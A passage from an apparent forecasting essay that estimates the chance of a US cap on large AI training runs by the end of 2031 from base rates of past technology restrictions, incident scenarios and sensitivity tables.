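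We can correct for the selection of cases by assuming that for each of the six technologies, there was another that caused similar alarm but that nobody restricted. This adds 30 years without a rule. AI adds almost four more, since the open letter calling for a pause on large training runs appeared in March 2023 and the United States has not imposed a cap since.

| Step | Chance per year | Chance over five years |
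|---|---|---|
| Six cases (1 rule in 29 years) | 3.4% | 16% |
| Add six unrestricted technologies (1 in 59) | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| Add AI's four years without a cap (1 in 63) | 1.6% | 7.7% |

The four years without a cap on AI make little difference because they are a small part of the record. The assumption about unrestricted technologies matters much more, and no good data supports it.

AI is also more valuable, commercially and militarily, than most of the technologies in the sample. CFCs, the only case with a direct limit, had substitutes and little military value. Halving the five-year chance to allow for this gives about 3.8%.

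That figure best fits a future without a severe AI incident, because none of the six restrictions followed a sudden disaster of the kind people fear from AI. Suppose a severe incident is one that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, similar to the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The break-in at Hugging Face was well below this level. Let s be the chance of a severe incident early enough for the government to respond by the end of 2031. The chance of a cap is then

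P = s × (chance with an incident) + (1 − s) × (chance without one).

Suppose s is 25%, and that a cap would follow such an incident 20% of the time. The second figure is well below half because a government could instead shut down the model involved, require safety tests or license future training. The result is

P = 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 3.8% ≈ 8%.

Futures with a severe incident are only a quarter of the total but contribute more than half of this probability. Metaculus's 40% forecast for a capacity limit before 2050 implies about 10% over five years. The two figures are close, but the calculation involves so many guesses that their agreement is weak support for either.

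### How the answer changes

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Chance of a cap by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| The six cases need no correction for selection | 10% |
| No reduction for AI's commercial and military value | 11% |
| Past restrictions on research funding count as limits | 17% |
| Severe incident has a 10% chance | 5% |
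| Severe incident has a 50% chance | 12% |
| A cap follows 5% of severe incidents | 4% |
| A cap follows 50% of severe incidents | 15% |

Under the looser count in the fourth row, four of the same six past cases, rather than just one, produced a limit within five years. Including the extra three would make sense if AI companies depended on federal grants. They don't, so the stricter count is probably the better guide.

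The two assumptions about incidents have the largest combined effect. If a severe incident has a 10% chance and a cap would follow 5% of the time, the total probability of a cap is about 4%. If both figures are 50%, it is about 27%. There is little historical evidence for choosing between these estimates, because no widely used AI system has yet caused a severe incident.

The middle definition also includes licensing, so the FDA's claim of authority over human cloning, which came after about two years, counts as a second case. The chance without an incident rises to 7.8% by the same method. If the chance of a licence or a cap after an incident is 35%, the total chance is about 15%, nearly twice the figure for a cap alone.

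The six cases are hardly needed under the broad definition, which includes indirect limits. The United States has issued about one major rule a year tightening access to AI chips since October 2022, although it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Even at half that pace, the chance of at least one more such rule by the end of 2031 would be about 92%.
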